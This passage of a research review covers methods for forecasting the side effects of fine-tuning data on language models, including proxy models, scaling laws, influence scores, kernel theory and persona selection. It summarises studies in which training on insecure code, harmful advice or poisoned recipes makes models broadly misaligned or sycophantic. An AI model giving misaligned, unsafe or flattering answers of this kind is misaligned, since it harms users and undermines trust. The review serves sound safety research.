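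EK-FAC did worse in Rosser and Lee's test than in Paulo and colleagues', but the two tests measured different abilities. Rosser and Lee's mainly required separating bad advice from good, which is easy for a language model. In Paulo and colleagues' career data, every example was bad, so the method had to find the most damaging ones. Paulo and colleagues also tested a mixture of good and bad advice, which WildGuard separated almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC). Removing EK-FAC's top 20% of examples still reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's.

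Rosser and Lee think that the behaviours they couldn't remove were probably already in the model before this training. On this view, almost any assistant data moves the model into a general assistant role, which includes using bold text and giving balanced answers. Their finding that all seven behaviours except refusal also increased when they trained on coding problems alone supports this. Their runs used only about 1% of the full dataset and a LoRA adapter, so individual examples might have more effect in full training. The target model's earlier training may be more useful for predicting behaviours like these than any score for the new examples.

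## Training a smaller model or a shorter run first

Most influence scores require a full training run on the candidate dataset, so a developer may prefer to train a proxy model on the dataset or a sample of it. The proxy is smaller than the target model or takes less compute to train. The developer measures the proxy's behaviour directly and uses it to forecast the target model's. A developer with several candidate datasets repeats this for each one, and usually assumes that the dataset that produces the best proxy will also produce the best target model.

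Training a smaller model first can save a lot of compute. Pretraining takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Developers usually increase both in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A proxy model with 150 million weights therefore needs 0.15², or about 2%, of the compute for a target model with a billion. Testing 25 datasets this way takes a little over half the compute of one full run.

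The developer must choose the size of the proxy model, the number of tokens, the learning rate and the measurement. Each choice can change which dataset looks best. Most of the evidence on these choices concerns loss and test scores in pretraining, where full runs are too expensive to repeat.

### How well small models predict loss and test scores

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six sets of test text. Six of the datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods picked the other four. Across the ten datasets, the losses of models with 57 million weights closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million weights, which used 370 times less, still tracked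 the large models well on four of the six test sets, but less well on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

A proxy model can be useful even if it is bad at the task. On two multiple-choice tests, some of the small models scored no better than chance, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models. This is possible because loss can reflect changes that accuracy misses. If a better dataset raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 10%, the model may still choose a wrong answer, but its loss will fall.

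Ten datasets is a small sample, and some of these were very different from each other, which makes them easier to rank. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *DataDecide*, with 25 pretraining datasets, several of which were the same web text filtered in different ways. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each dataset with three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in the small models also did so in the billion-weight models. They call the share of pairs for which this held the decision accuracy.

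Suppose large models trained on three datasets have average scores of 50, 48 and 47, and small models trained on the same datasets have scores of 31, 29 and 30. The small models' scores correctly rank the first dataset above each of the others, but put the second and third in the wrong order. The decision accuracy is two out of three pairs, or 67%.

Comparing models with 150 million weights correctly identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the picks were wrong. Some pairs may have no clear winner, because the scores of billion-weight models trained on the same data with different seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests.

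The main alternative to ranking datasets at one small size is to train models of several sizes on each dataset and fit a scaling law, which is a curve that predicts performance at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues used one curve to predict loss from compute and another to predict accuracy from loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

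$C$ is the compute, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small models' results. The second curve is S-shaped because accuracy often stays near chance until the loss is low enough, then rises quickly. The researchers tried eight versions of this method, and none identified the better datasets more accurately than ranking them at one model size with the same compute. A developer who only wants to choose between datasets can therefore probably skip fitting the curves.

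Checkpoints from partway through training a larger model were also about as good a guide as finished smaller models that had used the same compute.

### Measuring something that changes in a small model

The compute needed to predict which dataset is better depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models were enough, using 100,000 times less compute than the full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the billion-weight model itself gave better predictions than a trivial forecast.

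Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy often helped with small models. With this kind of measurement, Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80% of pairs right on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, using 0.01% of the compute of the full run, which is roughly enough to train a model with 10 million weights in the same way.

Difficult reasoning is harder to measure in small models. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025), a model with a billion weights tended to become less accurate on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, as it trained on more data, while larger models improved steadily. A developer relying on the small model would have concluded that more training on this data made models worse at mathematics.

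Their solution, rBridge, has a much stronger model write out the reasoning for each problem. It then measures how much probability the proxy model gives to each token of that reasoning:

$$\text{score of a token} = -\log p_{\text{proxy}}(\text{token}) \times w(\text{token})$$

The weight $w$ is the stronger model's confidence in the token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is meant to make steps that matter for the answer count more than layout or wording. Suppose the proxy model gives a probability of 0.2 to a crucial number and 0.05 to a line break. Without weights, the line break adds 3.0 to the loss and the number adds 1.6. With a weight of 0.1 on the line break and 0.9 on the number, the line break adds 0.3 and the number adds 1.4.

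Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the same problem of ranking 25 datasets and ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly using proxy models of under 100 million weights. The other measurements they tried needed at least 100 times more compute to do equally well. This result covers only two tests, one of science questions and one of common sense. They left out MATH500 because it was too noisy at this scale. Their experiments with harder problems and models of up to 32 billion weights mostly tracked training on the same dataset, so they are weaker evidence about choosing between datasets.

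The same idea might help with unwanted behaviour. If training raises the probability of a misaligned answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a developer who reads 200 answers from the proxy model will almost certainly see nothing wrong. They might notice the change if they measured the probability of misaligned answers written in advance, although a larger model might give different ones.

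Low loss after pretraining is also a poor predictor of how well a model will do after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, pretrained 50 versions of a billion-weight model in different ways and fine-tuned each one on the same tasks. The version with lower perplexity, a measure based on the loss, did worse after fine-tuning in more than 60% of pairs, so choosing between two versions by perplexity was less accurate than choosing at random.

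This result may be partly because perplexity measures next-token prediction, and some of the versions had instead learned to fill in missing passages, which put them at a disadvantage. A better guide than perplexity was the number of correct answers a version gave when its prompt included a few examples. A classifier that combined five measurements was better still, but it picked the wrong version in about 25% of pairs. It was more reliable when the difference between the two versions was large.

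### When the learning rate changes the ranking

The studies by Khaddaj, Magnusson and their co-authors suggest that small models rank datasets fairly well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that such rankings can depend on the training settings. They trained models with 125 million weights on either a well-known web dataset or a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. The original was better at one ordinary learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

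A single training step shows how this can happen. If the step uses learning rate $\eta$, the loss on the test data changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h$$

where $g$ measures how well the training gradient agrees with the gradient of the test loss, and $h$ measures how sharply the test loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose that dataset A has $g = 2$ and $h = 10$, and dataset B has $g = 1.5$ and $h = 2$.

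| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0195 | −0.0149 | A |
| 0.125 | −0.172 | −0.172 | equal |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.26 | B |

A's gradient points in a better direction, but large steps in that direction overshoot.

Wang and colleagues also object that studies such as DataDecide train every model with the same settings, whereas a company would adjust the settings to suit the dataset it chose. They think a proxy model should predict how good each dataset will be after that adjustment. They ranked 23 datasets by this standard, using target models with up to a billion weights. Rankings from proxy models trained at standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with the target models' ranking. Reducing the learning rate raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy model they tried. They recommend a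 rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual.

The two studies' results conflict less than they might seem to, because the studies test different things. DataDecide is a fair test of which dataset is best with one fixed recipe, which is what a developer who will keep that recipe needs to know. The learning rate is a bigger concern for a developer who will adjust the recipe later.

It is less clear that a very low learning rate would help to forecast side effects. Such a low rate makes the ranking depend mainly on how well gradients agree at the start of training, which the one-step influence estimate also measures. A behaviour that develops only after the model has changed substantially might not appear in such a run. Wang and colleagues tested pretraining runs that used each text once, whereas fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset.

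### Starting the real run and stopping early

A developer can also train the target model itself for a short time. TuneAhead, from Luo and colleagues, trains it on the candidate dataset for 100 steps, which took just under eight minutes on average in their tests. The developer gets a forecast before the full run, though not in the strict sense, since some training on the dataset has already happened.

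TuneAhead represents each planned training run with 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how poorly the target model predicts the text. The other ten come from a short training run and include how quickly and smoothly the loss falls and how much the weights change. A set of decision trees, fitted to the results of earlier complete runs, uses these numbers to predict the model's final score on a test such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

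| Method | Typical error on MMLU, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extending the early loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 |
| The dataset's description only | 3.50 |
| The short run only | 3.38 |
| Scores of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| TuneAhead, with both description and short run | 1.47 |

Predictions that use both kinds of information have less than half the error of predictions that use either one alone. Extending the short run to 200 steps brought almost no further improvement.

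These errors are probably lower than a developer with completely new data should expect. Luo and colleagues made their datasets from a few public sources by taking samples, selecting subjects and adding wrong labels. They divided the runs into training and test sets, so a test dataset may closely resemble one that the predictor was trained on. The predictor also has to be fitted separately for each target model. When it was fitted to only 400 earlier runs of Llama-3-8B, its typical error was 5.02 points.

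A developer can use the predictions to decide which runs to finish. In one test, 38% of the planned runs would have scored above 55% on MMLU. If a developer had finished only the runs that TuneAhead expected to pass this mark, they would have kept 94.5% of the good runs and saved 58% of the compute, even after counting the compute used by the short runs.

TuneAhead also shows which of the 24 numbers lowered a prediction. For one run, it predicted a score of 21.2%, mainly because of an unstable loss and a dataset full of duplicates and outliers. The actual score was 20.2%. After the researchers lowered the learning rate, changed two other settings and cleaned the data, the score rose to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

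More time in the short run does not always bring a better forecast. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error after a short run of cost $c$ into two parts:

$$\text{error}(c) = \text{floor} + V(c), \qquad V(c) \ge K c^{-\alpha}$$

The floor is the variation in results that would remain even if the forecaster had watched the whole training run. $V(c)$ is the part of the error that lengthening the short run can reduce, and $\alpha$ limits how fast it can fall. If $V(c)$ falls as fast as this limit allows, doubling the length of the short run halves it when $\alpha$ is 1, but removes only 7% of it when $\alpha$ is 0.1. On simple tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the dataset's description may be almost enough to predict the result. On mathematical word problems, useful signs can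 appear late, so a longer run is worth the extra compute. On very noisy tasks, the floor is high and extra steps are mostly wasted.

TuneAhead predicts how well a model will perform, not what side effects the training will have, and Luo and colleagues warn against using it as a safety filter. Most of its inputs would hardly differ between a dataset of insecure code that users had requested and one with the same code given without warning, although only the second dataset makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Someone could fit a similar predictor to misalignment rates instead of test scores, but this would require many earlier runs with measured side effects, and probably some inputs that reflect what the answers mean.

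### Whether unwanted behaviour appears at small scale

Small models can show some of the side effects that worry developers. Turner and colleagues trained models on harmful advice and produced emergent misalignment in ones as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to find thousands of datasets with side effects. A developer who fine-tuned one of these small models on bad medical advice would have had a clear warning of what the same data might do to a larger model.

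Stranger kinds of generalisation have been harder to reproduce in small models, possibly because they require more knowledge. For example, none of the cases Qiu tried produced a surprising effect in models of up to 14 billion weights. Even a small model has trained on plenty of careless advice and can learn to give more. But a model can adopt Hitler's views after training on harmless facts about him only if it already associates those facts with him. A small model may not, and would then learn only the facts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Qiu's attempts may have failed for other reasons, such as different training settings.

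So a warning from a proxy model is more informative than the absence of one. Suppose that one dataset in ten has a certain side effect in the target model. The proxy model shows this effect for 70% of those datasets, and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. If the proxy model shows nothing, the probability that the target model will have the side effect falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 3.4\%$$

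If the effect depends on knowledge that the proxy model usually lacks, and the proxy shows the effect for only 10% of the harmful datasets, the probability that the dataset is harmful falls only to 9.5%. The developer has then learned almost nothing from the training run. They could first check how often the proxy shows the effects seen in larger models by training it on a few datasets whose effects on those models are known.

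Results from other models are still somewhat useful on average. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, they helped language models make better forecasts. Like influence scores transferred between models, a proxy model will probably reveal some of the target model's problems and miss others.

### Predicting behaviour on one subject from another

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a numerical rule that would hold across models. Besides the runs on three layers at a time described earlier, they fine-tuned all the layers of the same five models (7 to 14 billion weights each) on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often the models gave such answers on other subjects, such as home repairs. They varied the training settings, including learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01, so that some models hardly learned the behaviour and others showed it almost all the time.

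For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line, once the researchers had converted the rates with a function called the probit:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour on the training subject, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share on the other subject. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a small change in percentage points can reflect a large change in the model. Since shares of 0% and 100% have no finite probit, the researchers add half an answer to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 256 becomes 0.5 out of 257.

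Suppose that earlier runs gave a line from medical advice to home repairs with $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$. (These numbers are invented, though the slope is similar to those that the researchers measured.) A new model gives unsafe medical advice in 90% of its answers. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so the predicted value for home repairs is −0.8 + 0.6 × 1.28 = −0.03, which corresponds to 49%. The same line gives these predictions for other rates:

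| Unsafe medical answers | Probit | Predicted probit for home repairs | Predicted unsafe answers about home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.57 | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.80 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.28 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.43 | 67% |

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line per pair of subjects to the results from all five models. In the 14 pairs of their main analysis, the lines had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, so they explained at least 90% of the variation in the converted rates. The wide range of learning rates probably raised these values, because a line can easily explain most of the difference between models that have learned nothing and models that have learned the behaviour thoroughly. The smaller differences between runs with sensible settings are harder to explain.

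A better test of forecasting is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, so the predictions were worse than always predicting the new model's average rate. A forecaster would not know that average beforehand, so this is a demanding comparison. The same errors also lower $R^2$ more when the rates barely vary. The worst $R^2$ was −6.81, with a typical error of 14.3 percentage points.

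In percentage points, the two behaviours were about equally predictable, with a median typical error of 10.1 points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. The developer in the worked example should therefore expect a rate of roughly 40% to 60% for the model, though the error could be larger.

One model's slope can also differ greatly from the others'. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Suppose two models each give unsafe medical advice 20% of the time when their rate for sports is 50%. If more training raises the sports rate to 90%, the medical rate should rise to 26% for a model with a slope of 0.16 and to 42% for one with a slope of 0.5. A forecaster could not have predicted OLMo's low slope from the other models.

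To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a developer needs earlier runs on the same pair of subjects, which they may not have. To use the formula, they also need the new model's rate on the training subject, which they cannot measure until the model has been trained. The formula is therefore most useful after training, when it can estimate the model's behaviour on a subject the developer has not tested. To use it before training, they would first have to predict the rate on the training subject, perhaps from a short run or a proxy model, and errors in that prediction would carry over into the estimate for the other subject.

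The lines also come from varying the model and the training settings while keeping the data for each training subject the same. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know whether another collection of bad medical advice, perhaps milder or more obviously wrong, would follow the same line, and these results don't show that. The five models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results also don't show whether a much smaller proxy model or a much larger target model would lie on the line.

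The line also depends on the judge. On 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, the main judge marked 25.4% as unsafe, but a judge using the standard instructions from research on emergent misalignment marked 4.3% as misaligned. The rates followed a line with either judge, but a line fitted to one judge's rates could not predict the other's.

### The effect of training only some layers

Changing most of the usual training settings moved models along the same line. A lower learning rate, for example, reduced unsafe answers on other subjects mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour on the training subject. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay or using LoRA instead of full training changed the slope for unsafe advice by at most 0.13. A developer could probably fit a line with one of these recipes and reuse it for another.

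The choice of layers had a larger effect on the slope. With medical training and home-repair questions, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within a single model.

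A lower slope does not always mean fewer unsafe answers, because the intercept can also differ. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared runs whose unsafe rates on the training subject were within two percentage points of each other. Across all comparisons, training the last layers reduced the unsafe rate on other subjects by a median of only about 2 points. In the comparisons where both models gave unsafe answers on the training subject at least half the time, the median reduction was 28 points.

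Whichever layers the researchers trained, models that flattered users about legal questions did so about as often on finance, security and sport. A developer could therefore expect sycophancy to spread almost completely to other topics in models like these, but would need a separate line for unsafe advice if they planned to train only the last layers.

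## What learning theory can say in advance

The methods in the earlier sections all measure a text, an activation, a gradient or a smaller model. A good theory of learning would let a forecaster calculate how a model will behave from a description of the model, the data and the training recipe. Some theories already allow exact predictions, but for systems much simpler than language models. Others deal with the behaviour that worries developers, but researchers mostly proposed them after seeing the results they explain.

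### Why classical bounds are little help

A generalisation bound guarantees that a model's error on new inputs will exceed its training error by at most a certain amount. Suppose that a training procedure can return any of $N$ rules, and that the $n$ training examples come independently from the same source as the test inputs. With probability at least $1-q$,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/q)}{2n}}$$

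With 1,000 possible rules, 10,000 examples and $q = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.022, so the test error is at most about 2.2 percentage points above the training error.

A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so $N$ is 2 to the power of 112 billion. With the same 10,000 examples, the last term is about 1,970. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Training only a LoRA adapter of width 16 on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix reduces the term to 8.5, which is still too large for the bound to be useful.

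Counting rules more cleverly would not solve the problem. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and others trained standard image classifiers on randomly labelled images, and the classifiers learned to fit the labels. Such a classifier can only guess on new images, though the same model does well when trained on real labels. A bound that depends only on the kind of model and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it can't promise good results on real labels. Some later bounds are tighter because they use the trained weights, but a forecaster doesn't have those before training.

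Even a tight bound would apply only to test inputs from the same source as the training data. In the bracket experiment, the counting and nesting rules both have zero error on that source, so a bound can't be used to predict which one a model will follow on inputs from other sources.

### What kernel theory predicts

Theory is much more successful with kernel regression, a simpler way of learning from examples. A kernel $K(x, x')$ is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. To answer for a new input $x$, the method adds up its similarities to the training inputs:

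$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

It sets the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to fit the training answers. It may also apply a penalty, called the ridge, that keeps its predictions from varying too sharply.

Any function the method could learn is a sum of basic patterns called eigenfunctions, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which depends on the kernel and on how often each kind of input occurs. Patterns with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn.

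Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a formula for the learnability of each pattern, which is the share of it that the method reproduces on average:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves } \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the ridge. Suppose there are only two patterns, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, one training example and no ridge. The second equation becomes

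$$\frac{9}{9+\kappa} + \frac{1}{1+\kappa} = 1$$

which gives $\kappa^2 = 9 \times 1$, so $\kappa = 3$. The learnabilities are therefore 9/12 = 0.75 and 1/4 = 0.25. Other pairs of eigenvalues divide the single example differently:

| Eigenvalues | $\kappa$ | Learnability of pattern 1 | Learnability of pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 and 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 and 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

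Pattern 2 has the same eigenvalue in the last two rows, but it becomes harder to learn when pattern 1 gets stronger. Simon and colleagues proved that, without a ridge, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to the number of training examples, so no kernel can learn every pattern well from a small dataset.

The theory also gives the expected squared error. If the target contains an amount $v_i$ of each pattern and the training answers contain no noise, the error is

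$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\,\sum_i (1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2\, v_i^2$$

With eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the error is 0.17 when the target consists only of pattern 1 and 1.5 when it consists only of pattern 2. The second error is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero, because the method fits much of pattern 2 as pattern 1.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) tested an equivalent formula on images of handwritten digits. The formula predicted how quickly the error would fall as the training set grew, and the experiments matched closely. It also correctly predicted that distinguishing 0 from 1 would take fewer examples than distinguishing 8 from 9. The formula has no constants that can be adjusted to fit the results, so this is a real success. However, the calculation uses the correct label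 for every image, including those outside the training set.

These results assume that training and test inputs come from the same source. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, removed this assumption by measuring how much the patterns overlap on the test inputs. Two patterns that are uncorrelated in the training data may be correlated in the test data, so a mistake about one can add to or cancel a mistake about the other. Canatar and colleagues used their formula to find mixtures of 8s and 9s on which the error should be unusually high or low, and both kernel regression and a wide neural network behaved as predicted.

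Kernel theory can therefore predict a method's answers on out-of-domain inputs if the forecaster knows the kernel, the training data and the test inputs. Predicting the error also requires the correct answers. In the bracket problem, a kernel method would label `())(` according to that string's similarities to the training strings, so whether it favoured counting or nesting would depend on the choice of kernel.

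### How closely fine-tuning resembles kernel regression

Wide neural networks behave like kernel regression if training hardly changes their gradients. The kernel is then the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by their gradients at the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

This is the same kind of gradient similarity that appeared in the formula for a single training step and in the one-step influence estimate. If it stayed fixed throughout fine-tuning, a forecaster could calculate the result from the untrained model.

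Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They checked whether the kernel matched the accuracy of fine-tuning closely, whether a straight-line approximation captured at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same during training. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all three tests, though the researchers chose the thresholds by hand.

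| Task, with 16 examples per label | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentiment of product reviews (CR) | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% |

The wording of the task mattered. For film reviews, the prompt turned the task into filling in a word such as "great" or "terrible", which RoBERTa could already do fairly well. For TREC, the prompt was only a colon. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a very wide model approaches kernel regression if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task, because the model then needs only a small change. A safety-trained assistant rarely gives deliberately harmful advice, so training it to do so may require a larger change than these tasks did.

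In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuning more predictable by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced the difference between the model's predictions and those of its linear approximation by about a third, with almost no loss of accuracy. On film reviews, weak penalties did not reduce the difference.

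They also tried to predict accuracy from the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. They calculated it from only 32 training examples. For one choice of layers, the condition number fell as accuracy rose across four tasks, from 2,320 for the grammar task (73.3% accuracy) to 9.6 for IMDb film reviews (89.5%). On the largest dataset, the calculation took four minutes and training took almost 13 hours. But four tasks are very few, and the pattern may only reflect how hard the tasks are. When the researchers changed the trained layers on IMDb, the condition number varied from about 10 to 5,900 while accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. They argue that condition numbers are comparable only between runs that train the same kind and number of weights.

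*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly argues that language-model fine-tuning may be close to its linear approximation, but that explaining deep learning in general requires going beyond this approximation because neural networks also learn new features. The fine-tuning experiments mostly measure accuracy on the training task, so they don't show whether the approximation holds for unrelated questions.

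### Similarity and emergent misalignment

If fine-tuning resembles kernel regression, it should change a model's answers most on inputs the model already treats as similar to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues found such a pattern using activations instead of gradients. They measured how far each of 822 real user prompts that allow a harmful answer lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning.

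Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The researchers correlated averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which are much less noisy than single prompts, and reported the best layer for each combination. The pattern appeared in many layers, but a forecaster would have to choose one beforehand and should expect a weaker correlation.

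Distance may also partly measure how open-ended a question is. In the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, open-ended questions lay closer to the training data, and these leave more room for a harmful answer. This doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

Even if the correlation holds up, it predicts which questions are most at risk, not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment. Each test question would be the same distance from two datasets with the same prompts, even if one had good answers and the other had bad ones.

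### Whether broad behaviour is easier to learn

A theory of emergent misalignment has to explain why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and others argue that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights produces a low loss, and stable if small disturbances to the weights do little harm.

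A model with two features shows how efficiency could favour the broad solution. Suppose one feature is active whenever the model gives advice, with strength 2, and the other is active only for medical advice, with strength 1. To learn bad medical advice, the model needs weights $u$ and $v$ such that $2u + v = 1$. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that work, $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.2$. On a question about money, the medical feature is off, but the general one still contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the bad behaviour. If the strengths were swapped, the general feature would contribute only 0.2.

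Nothing in the training data distinguishes these two cases. The strengths come from what the model learned earlier, so we can use the principle that models learn the easier solution to make a forecast only if we measure which solution is easier for the target model.

The principle fits several known results. The model trained on poisoned seafood recipes could have learned to behave badly only on recipes with fish, but it behaved badly on questions about the sea in general. A forecaster who knew only the principle could have predicted that, but could also have predicted bad behaviour on all food with animal ingredients. The normal recipes in the data ruled out some of the possible rules, but the forecaster would still have had to list and compare the rest.

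When Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules, the apparent differences in misalignment at similar loss shrank as they sampled more answers. This would be expected if the broad solution is much easier to reach, but also if the learning schedule doesn't matter much, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

Evidence about stability needs particular care because it can reflect accidents of the dataset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but most of the effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. A theory that explained the fast recovery would have fitted that difference. After the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

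### Whether training selects a character

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of writer. In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out the persona-selection account, in which further training mostly selects among the characters the model can already imitate. Ordinary post-training selects a helpful assistant, and training on narrow harmful data may then make a different character more likely.

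Bayes' rule gives a rough way to calculate how a dataset changes which character the model infers. Suppose the model initially treats a careless programmer as 100 times more likely than a malicious one, but a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write each answer in the insecure-code dataset. After ten answers, the odds have shifted by a factor of $2^{10}$ = 1,024, and the malicious programmer is about ten times more likely than the careless one. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters are equally likely to supply it, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the careless one. This would explain why the request prevents most of the misalignment.

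The same calculation also predicts too much misalignment. Only a minority of the trained model's answers were misaligned, but the calculation implies that a dataset of 6,000 answers would make the malicious character almost certain, and the model would then give malicious answers nearly everywhere. Assuming that the trained model mixes characters, or that each character appears only in certain contexts, can fix this, but it requires more numbers that nobody has measured.

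Li and colleagues make a similar objection. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, substantially changed the rate of misalignment, and the code versions were on average 52.5% less effective at causing it. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models by comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. These results count against the idea that every dataset brings out the same evil character, but they don't rule out several different ones.

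*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the strongest evidence for the account. It identifies a small set of directions in the untrained model that four unrelated subjects shared. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the untrained model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Making the same change to the weight gradients had almost no effect.

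These experiments test the mechanism rather than a forecast for new data, since researchers already expected the data to cause misalignment. The first gradient step could still help with forecasts, because even that step pushed the model along these directions, and more strongly for data that implied worse intentions. A forecaster can calculate it before training and compare candidate datasets.

Forecasters can also use persona selection to work out what to test for. Ibrahim and colleagues used similar reasoning when they expected warm models to be reluctant to contradict people. They were considering one known trait, however, and an unfamiliar dataset may fit characters that no forecaster has thought of.

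### The Persona Hierarchy Model

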